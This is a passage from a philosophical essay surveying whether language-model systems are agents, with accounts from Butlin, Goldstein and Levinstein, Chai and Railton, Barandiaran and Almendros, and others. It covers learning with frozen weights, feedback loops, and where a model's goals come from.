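Butlin's condition might cover even a reasoning model with no tools. Rewarding correct answers makes useful intermediate steps more likely, including steps that look nothing like an answer. The model's actions would be the lines it writes, much as a mathematician working in her head acts by choosing what to try next. Whether a particular model qualifies depends on whether it learned to write a step because such steps tend to lead to the solution, or because solutions in its training data usually contained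 similar sentences. A change of approach that rescues a failing solution would be better evidence of agency than steps that don't affect the answer.

The survey also covers Leonard Dung's account, which, like Chai and Railton's, treats agency as having several dimensions. Language models score low on autonomy because they need prompts, and low on efficacy because they don't interact directly with the physical world. Overall, the survey judges them to be more like passive tools than actors that start things themselves. That describes a chatbot well but fits Coscientist less well, because Coscientist could run an experiment, though it also scores low on autonomy because someone had to ask for the experiment first.

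Goldstein and Levinstein ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models have beliefs and desires. Under interpretationism, one of the theories they consider, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behavior. Suppose a model is looking for a flight, finds that one website is down, tries another and stops once it has a ticket. The natural explanation is that it wants to book a flight and believes it can do so on the second website. This explanation becomes much less useful if a small change in the wording of the request makes the model do something unrelated.

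Under interpretationism, only the resulting behavior matters, so no particular loop is required. But a model that only answers questions gives us little behavior to explain, and the tool loop gives it many more ways to pursue or abandon a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein find that language models' behavior in games suggests the right kind of planning, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They are much more confident that the models have internal representations of the world, which isn't enough for beliefs and desires.

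### Do frozen weights rule out agency?

The comparison with the slug suggests a more careful argument. An agent has to be able to learn, and a model with fixed weights can't. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a version of this based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. Her argument has two premises:

1. You have a belief only if you are obliged to change it when you get strong evidence against it.
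2. You are obliged to do something only if you are able to do it.

If a deployed model can't change its mind, then it has no beliefs. On accounts that explain actions by beliefs and desires, it therefore can't act either.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do change their minds, because they learn from their context. Suppose a model is about to book a meeting room for Tuesday. It checks the calendar, reads that the room is taken and books Wednesday instead. The new evidence changed what the model did even though its weights stayed the same, which is enough to defeat the argument as stated.

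They add that a model may have some representations in its activations that respond to evidence and others stored in its weights that don't. They also point out that people forget, so losing what you have learned doesn't show that you never learned it. The comparison is only partly convincing, since people forget some of what they learn, while a model with no outside memory loses everything it learned in a conversation once the text is gone.

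Outside memory can store skills as well as facts. Buckner describes Voyager, a system that used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager saved the programs that worked and combined them in later plans. Its set of skills grew with experience, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require, even though the new ones were stored in files rather than in the network.

Barandiaran and Almendros could accept all this and still object, because they think that an agent's actions shape the agent itself. Practicing the violin changes a person in a way that collecting notes about it doesn't. Whether stored text can substitute for changed habits is partly an empirical question, and people disagree about the same question in continual learning. But even if text worked just as well, someone who defines an agent by its self-sustaining habits could still say that the model itself hadn't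 changed.

Changing a model's weights is also not enough to make it an agent. Chai and Railton observe that people don't usually regard handwritten-digit recognizers as agents, because these systems only classify things. Developers could retrain such a system every night on the day's images, and it would still only label digits.

### Is a loop enough?

A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It has a goal of sorts, a way to act and feedback from the outside world. If a feedback loop were enough for agency, the thermostat would be an agent.

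People who think of agency as a matter of degree can accept this fairly easily. Chai and Railton put motion-sensitive light switches at the bottom of the scale because they only give a fixed response to a stimulus. A thermostat belongs near them, well below the vacuum cleaner with its map. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would presumably exclude the thermostat, along with the automatic door, because nothing it does depends on what it has learned.

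The thermostat therefore shows that a loop isn't sufficient for agency in any interesting sense. A language model in a loop may still be an agent, because it can do many things the thermostat can't, such as describe several options, predict what each would lead to and try a different one if the first fails. The model gets these abilities from training, and the loop lets it use them over many steps.

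The thermostat does have one advantage, though, over a model that reads only its own reasoning, because it takes measurements from the room. If a model writes that a program now works, rereading that sentence gives it no new information about the program. The reasoning loop can still reveal a contradiction or an arithmetic slip, because the model already has the information needed to find these.

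This also means that whether a model computes iteratively and whether it is an agent are separate questions. The parity program repeats the same rule and uses its previous result at every step, but nobody would call it an agent. Strong evidence that a model's written steps depend on one another would show how it computes an answer, but not whether it is pursuing a goal.

### Whose goals are they?

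Someone may accept that a model can pursue a goal but still say that the goal belongs to the user. Chai and Railton note that people mostly set the goals of current AI agents and leave the systems to work out sub-goals and plans. For example, the passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, and the car works out how to get there.

A system's goal may be its own even if someone else supplied it. An employee who writes a report because her manager asked for it is still acting. That the model's other tendencies came from training doesn't settle the question either, because evolution and upbringing gave us many of ours. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that every self-driven system starts with goals from a designer or, metaphorically, from nature.

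But the employee also differs from the model in having goals of her own, which she can weigh against the request and would still have if her manager had said nothing. Deleting a model's prompt usually removes the goal it contained. Training does leave a model with some tendencies that persist across prompts, such as refusing certain requests, but it is much less clear that these amount to a set of aims that the model balances against each other.

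Butlin makes a similar distinction, according to Millière and Buckner. To have desires, a system must not only pursue goals but also use them in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents don't meet this standard, because designers specify their goals. A system could therefore be an agent in Butlin's sense without wanting anything in the way a person does.

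Some systems generate their own goals. Buckner describes one, designed by Cédric Colas and colleagues, that operated in a text-based simulated kitchen. It used a language model to combine things it had already done, such as chopping a carrot, into new goals, such as cooking two orange ingredients, and then planned how to achieve them. This goes further than the robot's search for a lighter block, which was just another way to complete the task it had been assigned.

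Even if the system was assigned to invent goals, those goals could still be its own, just as the games a child invents don't belong to evolution because the child's curiosity came from it. The more serious objection comes from Barandiaran and Almendros, who would ask why the goal mattered to the system. The kitchen system doesn't eat, and nothing happens to it if the meal goes wrong. On their view, models produce text with the structure of purposeful work because they learned from people who had purposes, and chain of thought lets this structure shape what comes next. The system can follow a plan to the end without caring whether it succeeds.

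### Facts and definitions

Much of this disagreement is about the concept of agency, as the example of the bacterium shows. Barandiaran and Almendros treat it as a standard example of an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but lack the kind of autonomy that agents have, because they react as their species does and not according to what they have learned as individuals. Both sides could agree on every fact about how the bacterium moves and still disagree about whether agency depends on self-maintenance or on individual experience, so no experiment on bacteria will settle the question. Similarly, nobody claims that current language models maintain themselves as living things do, but people disagree about whether this matters for agency.

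People may also be talking about different systems. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it is hard to say whether "the system" is the text, the network or the hardware, and it could also be the surrounding software. Someone can deny that the network is an agent and still accept that the network, its saved notes and its tools form one together. The network by itself only produces probabilities for the next token, while the larger system can record a failure in its notes and try something else the next day.

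Other disagreements are factual. We can test whether a model keeps pursuing a goal when the prompt is reworded, whether it finds another route when the first is blocked, and whether it does this in situations unlike its training. We could also run the same model with different tools, memory formats and stopping rules. If it pursued the same aims in every setup, those aims would probably be a product of its weights. If its aims changed with the software, we could more accurately attribute them to the whole system, including the people who wrote the rules.
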